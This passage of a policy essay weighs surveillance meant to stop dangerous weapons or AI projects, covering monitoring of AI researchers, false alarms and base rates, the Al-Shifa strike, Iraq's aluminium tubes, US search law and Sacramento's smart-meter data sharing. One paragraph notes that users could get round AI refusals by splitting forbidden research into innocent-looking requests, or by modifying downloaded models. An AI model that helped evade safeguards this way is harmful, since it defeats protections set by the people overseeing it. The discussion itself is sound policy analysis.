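Supporters of a rule for monitoring AI researchers can argue that it differs in kind from monitoring everybody. They can point to people who handle dangerous pathogens in the United States, who must pass an FBI security check before they get access and again every few years. These workers know the rules when they take the job, the checks concern a particular risk, and they can avoid the checks by doing other work. The rest of the population is unaffected. Bostrom's narrower measures for biology include similar checks.

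Some of the proposed methods do not involve following anyone. A whistleblower programme gives staff a safe way to report violations without monitoring them. An auditor in an AI company checks its projects, much as a financial auditor checks its accounts. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. This required knowing who the scientists were, but not following them.

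Tracking researchers' whereabouts is harder to defend on these grounds. A laboratory worker loses access to the pathogen when the job ends, but an AI researcher who resigns keeps the knowledge. The draft agreement would cover people who used to work on AI, so changing careers would not end the tracking. Inspectors would also be looking for ideas, which appear in researchers' notes, reading and private conversations. Except for the camera, this would monitor the people on the list as closely as anything in Bostrom's paper.

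The other difficulty is deciding who belongs on the list. A few thousand specialists at a handful of companies form a recognisable group. But if a good student with a home computer could make the same discovery, inspectors would have to add students, hobbyists and programmers in other fields, and the list could grow to millions. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by covering only large computing projects, so their methods would miss smaller ones.

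Watching a small profession seems different in kind from general surveillance as long as the work requires an employer, expensive machines and rare skills, because membership then depends on access to something, as it does in a pathogen laboratory. If the skills and machines become common, membership depends only on what a person knows or might be curious about, and the two kinds of watching differ only in how many people are watched.

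AI may widen the group, because people can ask a model to do research they could not do alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. A hosted model that declined forbidden research would restrain millions of users without anyone reading their conversations, which makes refusal much less intrusive than referral. But the model would have to recognise forbidden research even when a user split it into small, innocent-looking requests, and the owner of a downloaded model could modify it so that it no longer refused.

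## False alarms and how they are resolved

Weapons projects are so rare that even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alerts, whether governments monitor buildings, sales or conversations.

### One workshop among a million premises

Suppose a country has a million business premises, and one of them hides a weapons workshop. A detector raises an alert at 99 per cent of real workshops (its *sensitivity*) and at 0.1 per cent of harmless premises. If inspectors scan all the premises once, they can expect about one true alert and 1,000 false ones (999,999 × 0.001).

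It is easy to mistake the 99 per cent for the chance that an alert is right. It is the chance of an alert at a real workshop, whereas an inspector needs the chance of a real workshop behind an alert. Bayes' rule gives that second figure: take the share of premises that are dangerous and cause an alert, and divide it by the share that cause an alert for any reason. With W for a workshop and A for an alert:

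P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(A | W) × P(W) + P(A | not W) × P(not W)]

P(W) is the *base rate*, the share of monitored premises that are dangerous before any alert. Here it is one in a million, and the probability that premises are dangerous after an alert is 0.00099, or about 1 in 1,011.

The alert still raises the probability of a workshop almost a thousandfold, but a team that can visit four premises a week would need nearly five years to check all those flagged.

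Many false alarms come from harmless things that really do produce the signal, and raising the detection threshold is a poor way to remove them. A large brewery gives off more heat and vapour than a small weapons workshop, so a higher threshold would exclude the workshop first. A higher threshold works better against false alarms caused by random noise. Raising it from 3.1σ to 4.8σ would cut the rate of these from one in 1,000 to one in a million, while the weakest signal that the detector caught 99 per cent of the time would rise only from 5.4σ to 7.1σ.

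### When a second test helps

A second test with the same accuracy would clear all but about one of the 1,000 false alerts and would almost certainly keep the true one. Each remaining alert would then have about a one in two chance of being real. If a third such test also flagged an alert, the odds that it was real would be about 970 to 1.

Repeated testing works only if the tests are independent, meaning that whatever causes a false positive in one does not also cause one in the next. Suppose there is one real alert among 1,000 false ones, breweries cause half of the false ones, and both tests respond to fermentation. All 500 breweries will test positive again, so an alert that is positive on both tests will have only about a 1 in 500 chance of being real. Testing for the DNA of a particular pathogen would help much more than measuring the vapour ten more times.

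Intelligence reports can share an error too. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports about mobile germ-weapons factories in Iraq. All of them came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, warns that frequent reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from one source.

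### Radiation alarms at the border

American border officers use about 1,300 radiation portals, large detectors that screen vehicles, cargo and mail. According to *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, by Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, the preferred method is to screen every vehicle and send the doubtful ones to a second inspection. The portals have to catch most real sources without sending more vehicles to the second inspection than it can handle.

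Tile and granite often contain natural uranium and thorium, and an officer has to resolve each alarm they cause, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. Medical patients also set off portals, and the instrument is working correctly when it detects them. Kouzes and Siciliano (2006), in *The Response of Radiation Portal Monitors to Medical Radionuclides at Border Crossings*, calculated that about one in 2,600 Americans carries a detectable amount of radioactivity at any time.

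Imaging Technology News (2007) mentions reports of security officials questioning patients who set off false alarms and, in some cases, strip-searching them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that clinics warn patients that they may set off alarms and give them documents to carry.

Engineers have reduced alarms by using the energy of the radiation to help distinguish natural materials from nuclear ones. X-Z Lab, a detector company, reports that a later recalibration by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cut alarms by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings, and saved officers more than 57,000 hours. More expensive equipment was less successful. *Radiation portal monitor*, on doc.surf, reports that the government cancelled a programme of more advanced portals in 2011 after problems that included a high rate of false alarms.

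The same type of radiation detector works very well at steelworks. According to HSToday, a security news site, steel scrap should contain no radioactive material, so the works can reject any load that sets off the detector. A border officer has to find out what caused the alarm, because naturally radioactive cargo such as granite has to be let through.

### Searching for terrorists in databases

Credit card companies catch fraud with *data mining*, the automated search of large databases for patterns. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hoped to find terrorists in the same way. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by the US National Research Council, reviewed the idea and concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

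Fraud is a much easier problem for data mining than terrorism. A card company has many known frauds to test its software on, and can usually settle a false alarm by contacting the customer. Terrorists are so rare that investigators have few examples to learn from, and an unusual pattern is much more likely to have an innocent cause. According to the review, the false leads would probably exhaust any reasonable number of investigators. It recommended that officials never arrest or search anyone, or deny them rights, solely because of a data-mining result.

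The review did support narrower uses. Software is useful for tracing the contacts and payments of someone already under suspicion, and it may help find patterns known from earlier attacks. Looking for suspicious groups could also produce fewer false alarms than scoring individuals, since most ambitious plots involve several people, but it would miss someone working alone.

Software has improved a lot since 2008 and may well raise fewer false alarms now. Its false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because nearly everyone in a database is innocent, but its sensitivity is harder to measure because there are still very few attackers to test it on.

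Even with an excellent system, it would be hard to protect the world from the people Bostrom worries about. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people were dangerous, a system with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 7,900 of the 8,000 dangerous people, along with about eight million people who were not dangerous.

### Whether sites produce fewer false alarms

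Supporters of site monitoring can argue that it produces fewer false alarms than monitoring people, because there are fewer sites than people and inspectors can visit each one. Whether there are fewer sites depends on which ones have to be monitored.

Suppose the country with a million premises has 60 million inhabitants, and five of them run the workshop. The table assumes the same detector accuracy throughout.

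| What the government scans | Number scanned | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings able to house a large AI project | 500 | 0.5 | About 2 in 3 |
| All business premises | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Business premises and homes | 26 million | 26,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| People | 60 million | 60,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

Site monitoring has a large advantage over monitoring people when a project needs a rare kind of building. If the workshop could be in any home, an alert about a building is less likely to be right than an alert about a person, because a project with five members has five people to detect but only one address.

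The better argument is that sites can be inspected. A visit can establish whether a hall contains centrifuges or a warehouse is full of AI chips, but nobody can inspect a person's intentions this way. The National Research Council distinguishes *capability*, which investigators judge from things like purchases and training, from *intent*, which they must infer from whom a person talks to or what that person reads. It considers judgements about intent much more subjective and more intrusive.

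Site monitoring loses much of this advantage with small biological laboratories, where even a visit may not reveal what the staff intend.

### The soil outside Al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The main physical evidence against the factory was a soil sample that the CIA said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. A CIA operative had reportedly taken the sample across the road from the factory.

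The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, recorded an American official's claim that EMPTA had no commercial use. Within days, The New York Times reported that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty disagreed, according to WSWS (1998), a socialist news site. Officials also said that the Al-Shifa plant made no commercial products. But on the day of the strike, Germany's ambassador in Khartoum told his government that the plant mainly produced medicines, according to *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

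Chemists also questioned the CIA's soil evidence. The factory's owner hired European laboratories to analyse samples from the ruins. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that when one laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, less than 2 per cent remained after five days. At that rate, less than one part in ten billion would remain after a month, the time the CIA's sample supposedly waited for analysis. Freezing or drying the soil might have slowed the loss. EMPTA's breakdown product should last for years, but the laboratories found neither it nor EMPTA in the ruins. The owner had an obvious interest in this result, and clean samples from one place do not rule out contamination elsewhere. The United States could have answered the doubts by sharing its sample, but according to Human Rights Watch, it refused to allow an independent analysis and rejected a UN investigation.

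The supporting intelligence was weaker than it looked. The 9/11 Commission found that White House counter-terrorism staff had linked Osama bin Laden to VX from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar conclusion independently, but both groups were probably relying on the same report. Mary McCarthy, a White House intelligence official, initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any action.

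Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, worried that the United States might spare the plant and someone might then release nerve gas in the New York subway. That risk is a serious reason to act without certainty, but also to spend a little more time and money on checking, because destroying the wrong factory would not have prevented such an attack.

A proper follow-up would have started with more soil samples, taken at several distances from the plant and at unconnected sites. Several laboratories could have analysed the samples without knowing where each came from, and looked for the breakdown product as well as EMPTA. Investigators could have traced the factory's chemical purchases and asked pharmacists whether they stocked its medicines. Sudan did not join the chemical weapons treaty until 1999, so the treaty's inspectors had no right to enter, but Washington could have asked for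 a visit. Asking might have given the owners time to remove evidence, but the missiles also destroyed much of it.

According to The New York Review of Books, later testimony from Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, partly supported the claim that the group had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. His testimony is only weak evidence about one factory in a large city. President Clinton and his senior advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, but the commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

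### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. The CIA thought they were meant for centrifuges. In an October 2002 estimate, most American intelligence agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

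All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as strong evidence that they were meant for that purpose. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence also depends on how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes for another reason. This was very likely, because the tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A purchase that is equally likely under two explanations gives no reason to prefer either.

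The tubes were also a poor choice for enrichment. The WMD Commission reports that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size to make one bomb a year, but was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department's experts pointed out that a centrifuge project would also need hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, which nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. The October estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as suspiciously high, although an American manufacturer had quoted $19.27 for a less precise version.

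The CIA grew more confident in its mistaken theory after an apparent second test, in which the US Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. But the army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied it. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story", and by then almost nothing Iraq said or did could have changed the agency's view.

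An earlier missed detection helps explain this. American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and their analysts were determined not to be fooled again. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, but found that the analysts' suspicion had become a presumption.

The agencies settled their official position by voting. Roughly ten of them had one vote each, and the CIA's view won a majority, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). Voting this way gives an agency that has tested the tubes the same weight as one that has only read another agency's report.

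A proper follow-up would have compared the tubes with the rocket drawings, looked for the missing centrifuge parts, and sent inspectors to the rocket factories to question the engineers. Much of this was possible before the war. The IAEA resumed inspections in late 2002. In March 2003, shortly before the United States and its allies invaded, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

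After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, interviewed Iraqi engineers and read their documents. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Some details were still odd. For example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes while trying to import better ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors.

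### From an alarm to a person

Investigators usually do best to start with cheap, unobtrusive checks. The table applies invented but plausible success rates to the 1,000 false alerts from the first example.

| Step | What it can show | False alerts left | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | The first reading was a fluke | 500 | Nobody by name |
| Check records | The site is a licensed brewery | 50 | Owners, staff and customers |
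| Visit | The equipment has an ordinary use | 5 | Everyone on the premises |
| Interview | The work has an innocent purpose | Perhaps none | The people questioned |

Investigators shift their attention from the place to people when they check the records, well before they visit. In this example, they would look into the owners of 500 harmless premises, enter 50, and question people at five. A radiation portal alarm can direct attention to a person immediately if the source is radioactive material in a patient's body.

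Software can hide the records of everyone who does not match a search, as Garfinkel and Drexler propose. But unless the search is nearly perfect, most of the people who match will be innocent, and someone will have to examine their records to clear them. For this reason the National Research Council called privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms".

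Governments can also take these steps with each other. In 2026 Sudan again faced accusations about chemical weapons, this time that its army had used chlorine. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reports that several countries formally asked Sudan for clarification through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspection body. A former official of the organisation said the material he had seen looked on the surface like a weapons programme. *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026), published by the think tank RUSI the same month, records an expert comment that images alone could not definitively verify an alleged stockpile of chlorine munitions. Although a request for clarification gives a guilty government time to hide things, it also lets an innocent one produce its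 records before anyone acts.

The United States struck the Al-Shifa factory before it had identified the owner, a businessman named Salah Idris. According to his lawsuit, officials learned within three days of the strike that he owned the factory, and unnamed officials then told reporters that he had ties to bin Laden. Idris sued, partly to have those statements declared false. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because judges may not second-guess such military decisions. It did not rule on whether the factory had made chemical weapons or whether Idris had any link to bin Laden.

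## Whether monitoring places and materials still monitors people

Advocates of material sensors promise that instruments aimed at things will not monitor people. American judges have had to examine that claim because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Before judges can decide whether the police acted reasonably, they have to decide whether using a dog, a heat camera or an electricity meter counts as a search. If it does not, the amendment places no limit on it.

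### A dog beside a car

The US Supreme Court made the clearest legal case for harmless detection in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for driving at 71 miles an hour where the limit was 65. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The dog reacted at the boot, the troopers found marijuana inside, and a court sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison. The stop took less than ten minutes, and the justices assumed that the troopers had no prior reason to suspect drugs.

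The Court ruled six to two that the sniff was legal. It reasoned that police conduct is a search only if it intrudes on a legitimate interest in privacy, and that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, meaning goods that are illegal to own. A well-trained dog reveals only contraband, so its sniff does not intrude on any legitimate interest in privacy. Garfinkel's argument about the bomb-sniffing dog has much the same structure.

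Justice David Souter, in dissent, disputed the claim about the dog's accuracy. He called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and pointed to a study, cited by Illinois itself, in which dogs raised false alarms between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the search. The majority replied that the trial record contained no evidence about error rates, and that Caballes had not shown how a mistaken alert by itself reveals anything private. That may be true of the alert, but after a false alarm the police open an innocent driver's boot and see whatever is in it, including private papers.

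The limit to contraband causes even more trouble for weapons preparation, because most of the signatures that could reveal a weapons project come from things people are allowed to have. The argument works for a sensor that detects only sarin, but not for one that detects heat, growth medium or castor seeds, which are all legal, or radiation, which may come from a hospital patient.

Both dissenting justices were more open to searches for weapons than to searches for drugs. Souter reserved judgement on detecting explosives and chemical or biological weapons, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the immediate danger would probably justify a bomb sniff even if it counted as a search. Airport searches provide a precedent. Simmons recounts in *Smart Surveillance* that the American government began searching all airline passengers after a series of hijackings in the late 1960s, and that courts allowed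 this without requiring suspicion of the individual.

This seems a sounder justification for weapons sensors than the claim that they search nobody, because a judge can weigh the danger against the intrusion. But a passenger about to board is much closer to a possible attack than someone working in a shed, so the airport cases give only limited support for using sensors to detect preparation.

### Heat from a house and a dog at the door

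At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, investigators in a parked car spent a few minutes scanning Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal imager. Part of the roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house, and the investigators concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under strong lamps. A search with a warrant found more than 100 plants.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled that using a thermal imager to measure heat from a home was a search and presumptively needed a warrant, even though it was physically the same kind of measurement as the survey of Ypsilanti's roofs. The government had argued that the imager recorded only heat that had already left the building. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left the building. The image was too crude to distinguish a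 marijuana grower's lamp from a bath, but the Court held that this did not matter because in the home "all details are intimate details".

The rule applies when the police use technology that enhances the senses to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least when the technology "is not in general public use". That condition could weaken the rule over time, since anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

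In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) the Court considered a drug dog again, this time at a house. Police in Miami had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana. They took a dog onto his porch and used its alert at the front door to get a warrant. The dog was as selective as the one in Illinois, yet the Court ruled by five votes to four that the police had carried out a search. Scalia's majority opinion relied on property law. Visitors have implied permission to walk up to a door, knock, and leave if nobody answers, but not to bring a police dog to look for evidence.

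| | Dog at a car (2005) | Imager at a house (2001) | Dog at a house (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the police were | Beside a car they had lawfully stopped | In a car on the street | On the porch |
| What the method could reveal | Illegal drugs, if the dog was accurate | Any strong source of heat | Illegal drugs, if the dog was accurate |
| Was it a search? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding reason | It revealed nothing legal | It revealed legal activity in a home | The police had no permission to be there for that purpose |

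The thermal imager differed from the dog at the car in what it could reveal, and the two dogs differed in where the police took them. The Court has therefore not settled how it would treat police use of a perfectly selective instrument to check a home from public land, such as a sarin detector on a lamp post outside. Three of the five justices in the *Jardines* majority would also have called the sniff an invasion of privacy, while the four dissenters thought that people cannot expect privacy for smells that reach places where the police may lawfully stand.

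### What a meter records

The warrant to search Kyllo's home had also relied on his utility bills. A traditional bill gives one total for a month or more, but a smart meter reports electricity use much more often, so its data can reveal more.

Suppose a quiet house draws 200 watts, and somebody boils a 3-kilowatt kettle for three minutes. The kettle uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours, too little to notice in a monthly total of 900, but enough to quadruple a 15-minute reading from 0.05 to 0.20. One such reading does not identify a kettle, but a meter takes 96 a day. After a few weeks, the first peak each morning suggests when someone gets up, and several days without peaks suggest that the house is empty.

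More frequent electricity readings can reveal which appliances are running, because each has a typical pattern of power use. German researchers showed in 2012 that, under favourable conditions, readings every two seconds could reveal which film was playing on a television.

Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity utility, installed smart meters that took readings every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. Residents sued, and in August 2018 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that collecting the readings was a search because they revealed at least as much about the inside of a home as Kyllo's thermal image. The court rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data, because they needed electricity and had no other supplier.

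The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable, because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and because modern meters help reduce costs and power cuts. They warned that their conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made the data easily available to the police.

### Thirty-three thousand tips in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public utility in California, shared customers' electricity data with police for more than a decade to help them find cannabis growers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose lawyers sued on behalf of residents. Several times a year, police asked the utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy use and to analyse hourly readings for suspicious patterns. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips.

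Heavy electricity use is weak evidence of a crime. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain it. The threshold for suspicion nevertheless fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 (an average of 9.6 kilowatts) to 2,800 in 2023 (3.8 kilowatts). One analyst's own home had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in a month, which is above the 2023 threshold.

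In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al*, Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. He says that on the first visit, one of them pushed his wheelchair aside and searched his home without a warrant. On the second, he says, they accused him of growing marijuana, told him the utility had reported high electricity use, and threatened to arrest him. Nguyen says nobody in his home has ever grown marijuana.

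State law requires utilities to keep customers' data confidential, but the utility relied on an exception for an "ongoing investigation", a phrase it had printed on the request form it gave police. In November 2025 the judge ruled that regular requests for data on whole postcodes, without any report of a crime, were not an investigation.

On 8 January, in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), two residents won against the utility under the confidentiality law but lost their claims against the city and their claim under the state constitution's search clause. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police customer data by postcode under that exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. In March, EFF sought about $2.1 million in its *Motion for Attorney's Fees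 and Costs* (2026).

The residents' victory is fairly narrow, because police can still ask about a particular address during an investigation and the legislature could widen the exception. EFF disputes the constitutional part of the ruling because the utility was searching detailed readings for the police and giving them the results. A sniffer dog also searches for the police, but it is trained to find illegal things, while the utility was looking for something legal.

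### People whom a check clears

Most of the 650,000 customers probably never appeared on a list. Under the reasoning in *Caballes*, a perfectly selective search would not have compromised any legitimate privacy interest of theirs. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected similar reasoning in December 2018, in a case about cameras in Bavaria that read the number plates of passing cars and compared them with police lists. The system immediately deleted any plate that was not on a list.

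In 2008 the same court had held that such a check did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates did not match. The court now reversed that position, because the police were checking every driver, including those who turned out not to be wanted. The judges thought that people should be able to travel without the state arbitrarily recording them or making them account for themselves.

The ruling did not ban the cameras. Under German law, an interference can be legal if it serves a sufficiently important purpose and is proportionate to it. In Germany the state has to justify even a check that clears someone, whereas an American court that finds no search need not require a justification under the Fourth Amendment. The German approach suits weapons sensors better, because it can permit a search for nerve agent and forbid the use of the same network to look for cannabis.

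### Radiation readings outside mosques

A radiation detector's reading doesn't depend on who owns the building, but people choose which buildings to measure. Kaplan (2005), in *Nuclear Monitoring of Muslims Done Without Search Warrants*, revealed a secret American programme, running since early 2002, to search for a terrorist nuclear bomb. The FBI and a nuclear emergency team from the Department of Energy measured radiation at more than 100 Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses, and at similar sites in at least five other cities. They had no warrants, and in many cases they went onto the property.

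Kaplan reported that at the programme's peak, three vehicles in Washington checked 120 sites a day, nearly all of them Muslim. Some staff who questioned whether this was legal reportedly faced threats to their jobs.

Officials confirmed and defended the monitoring in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Monitors for Radiation at Some Mosques*. They said teams had also used the equipment at events such as the 2004 political conventions and had found no suspicious radiation levels. One official argued that a car park or driveway "is not necessarily private property". A Justice Department spokesperson, quoted in JURIST's *FBI confirms radiation monitoring of Muslim mosques, businesses, homes* (2005), said the FBI acted only on specific information about a possible attack and did not target any group.

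A press release from the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) repeats a less clear-cut account from one of the magazine's sources, who recalled "a lot of false positives" but no bomb. Both accounts can be true if investigators found a harmless cause for each alarm.

Muslim leaders argued that the Kyllo ruling had already made such monitoring illegal. Their argument is strong for homes, because a detector outside a house can reveal something about the inside, and the radiation it picks up may come from a resident's cancer treatment. It is weaker for warehouses and mosques, because the ruling concerned the home. The Miami case later made it harder to defend taking an instrument up a private driveway, but no court is publicly known to have ruled on the radiation programme.

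The government had only a few vehicles and had to choose where to send them, and al-Qaeda really was interested in a radioactive bomb. A tip about a particular warehouse would have been a good reason to drive past it, but the religion of the people who use a building is a very poor reason, because almost none of them have anything to do with terrorism. The FBI seems unlikely to have had specific information about each of 120 sites a day.

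The choice of places also determines who suffers from false alarms. Suppose the vehicles made 120 visits on each of 250 days a year, and one visit in 1,000 caused a false alarm. There would be 30 false alarms a year, nearly all at Muslim sites, even if the detector were equally accurate everywhere. The vehicles would also have missed a bomb-maker at a place that was not on the list, and officials could have mistaken the lack of alarms there for evidence that they had chosen the right places.

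Officials can also select people after the measurements are taken. Sacramento's meters covered everyone, but EFF alleges that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of the utility's lists before passing it on for investigation. The court did not have to decide whether this happened, because the claims before it concerned confidentiality and unreasonable searches.

### Four questions for any sensor

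These cases suggest four questions to ask about a sensor that is supposed to watch only things:

1. What else does the signal reveal?
2. Does the place stand for an identifiable person?
3. How does someone choose the places?
4. What does an alarm permit officials to do?

The table applies them to four systems. The last two columns describe the least intrusive version of each that would still be useful.

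| System | What else it reveals | Whom the place identifies | How to choose places | What an alarm should permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National radiation network | Medical treatment, legal materials | Few people in a busy street, but a family at a house | A published rule, such as all ports and main roads | A second reading to identify the source |
| Sewage sensor on one street | Drugs, medicines and illnesses, if it can detect them | A few dozen residents | Tracing a substance upstream | A test at the next junction, and a warrant for a house |
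| Household meter | Sleep, absences and habits | The account holder and family | One address, after independent suspicion | Nothing without other evidence |
| Satellite survey of data centres | Construction and traffic | Usually a company | Building size and cooling equipment | Questions to the owner, then an inspection |

A radiation network can do well on all four questions, but only if its designers build it to do so. They could use detectors that recognise common medical isotopes and software that clears those readings without alerting an officer. Rosen's *Naked Scanners, GPS Tracking, and Private Citizens* describes a similar choice about airport body scanners. One version showed officers a graphic image of the passenger's naked body, while another showed a generic outline with arrows pointing to possible weapons. Both were meant to provide the same security. The American government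 chose the naked images and began testing the outline only in 2011, after public protests.

Sewage monitoring becomes more intrusive as investigators trace a substance towards its source. If 32 houses with an average of 2.5 residents share a pipe, a positive reading concerns about 80 people. Three junctions upstream, if each halves the number of houses, it concerns about ten. Investigators using the same test are then monitoring a few families instead of a district. If the samples are kept, a laboratory could also test them later for medicines. Destroying each sample after the agreed test would prevent that.

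Monitoring household electricity meters intrudes on people the most, and it would add little to the search for weapons. European data-protection regulators concluded in 2011 that smart-meter readings are generally personal data, because the meter's number can be traced to the account holder. The cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant that Kemp describes would use about 21,000 kilowatt-hours a month, more than seven times Sacramento's 2023 threshold, so it would stand out in a home. But its builders would probably rent commercial premises, where such use is ordinary. A small biological laboratory might use no more electricity than a house with a heat pump. Officials could look for unusual loads across a whole district without seeing any one customer's readings, but a small project would then be hard to notice.

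Limits on what officials may do after an alarm matter most when the sensor makes many mistakes. Rosen favours rules that let the government use broad monitoring against serious threats but bar it from using the results as evidence of unrelated minor crimes. Under such a rule, police who entered a house because of a radiation alarm and found cannabis could not prosecute the owner for it. This would remove much of the temptation to use weapons sensors for ordinary policing. Passing such a rule would be politically difficult. Rosen recalls that Senator Russ Feingold wanted similar limits in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, and found no political support for them.

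The satellite survey comes closest to not monitoring people. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and in *Kyllo* the Court later distinguished that case because an industrial complex lacks the special protection of a home. Large data centres are also public business, unlike household habits. CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers* reports that the Sacramento utility held a public meeting in November 2026 about how to serve large customers, with two possible data-centre projects under study.

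That advantage depends on the projects staying large. If they shrank to a few racks of servers, inspectors might want to look at the electricity use of small firms and private homes.
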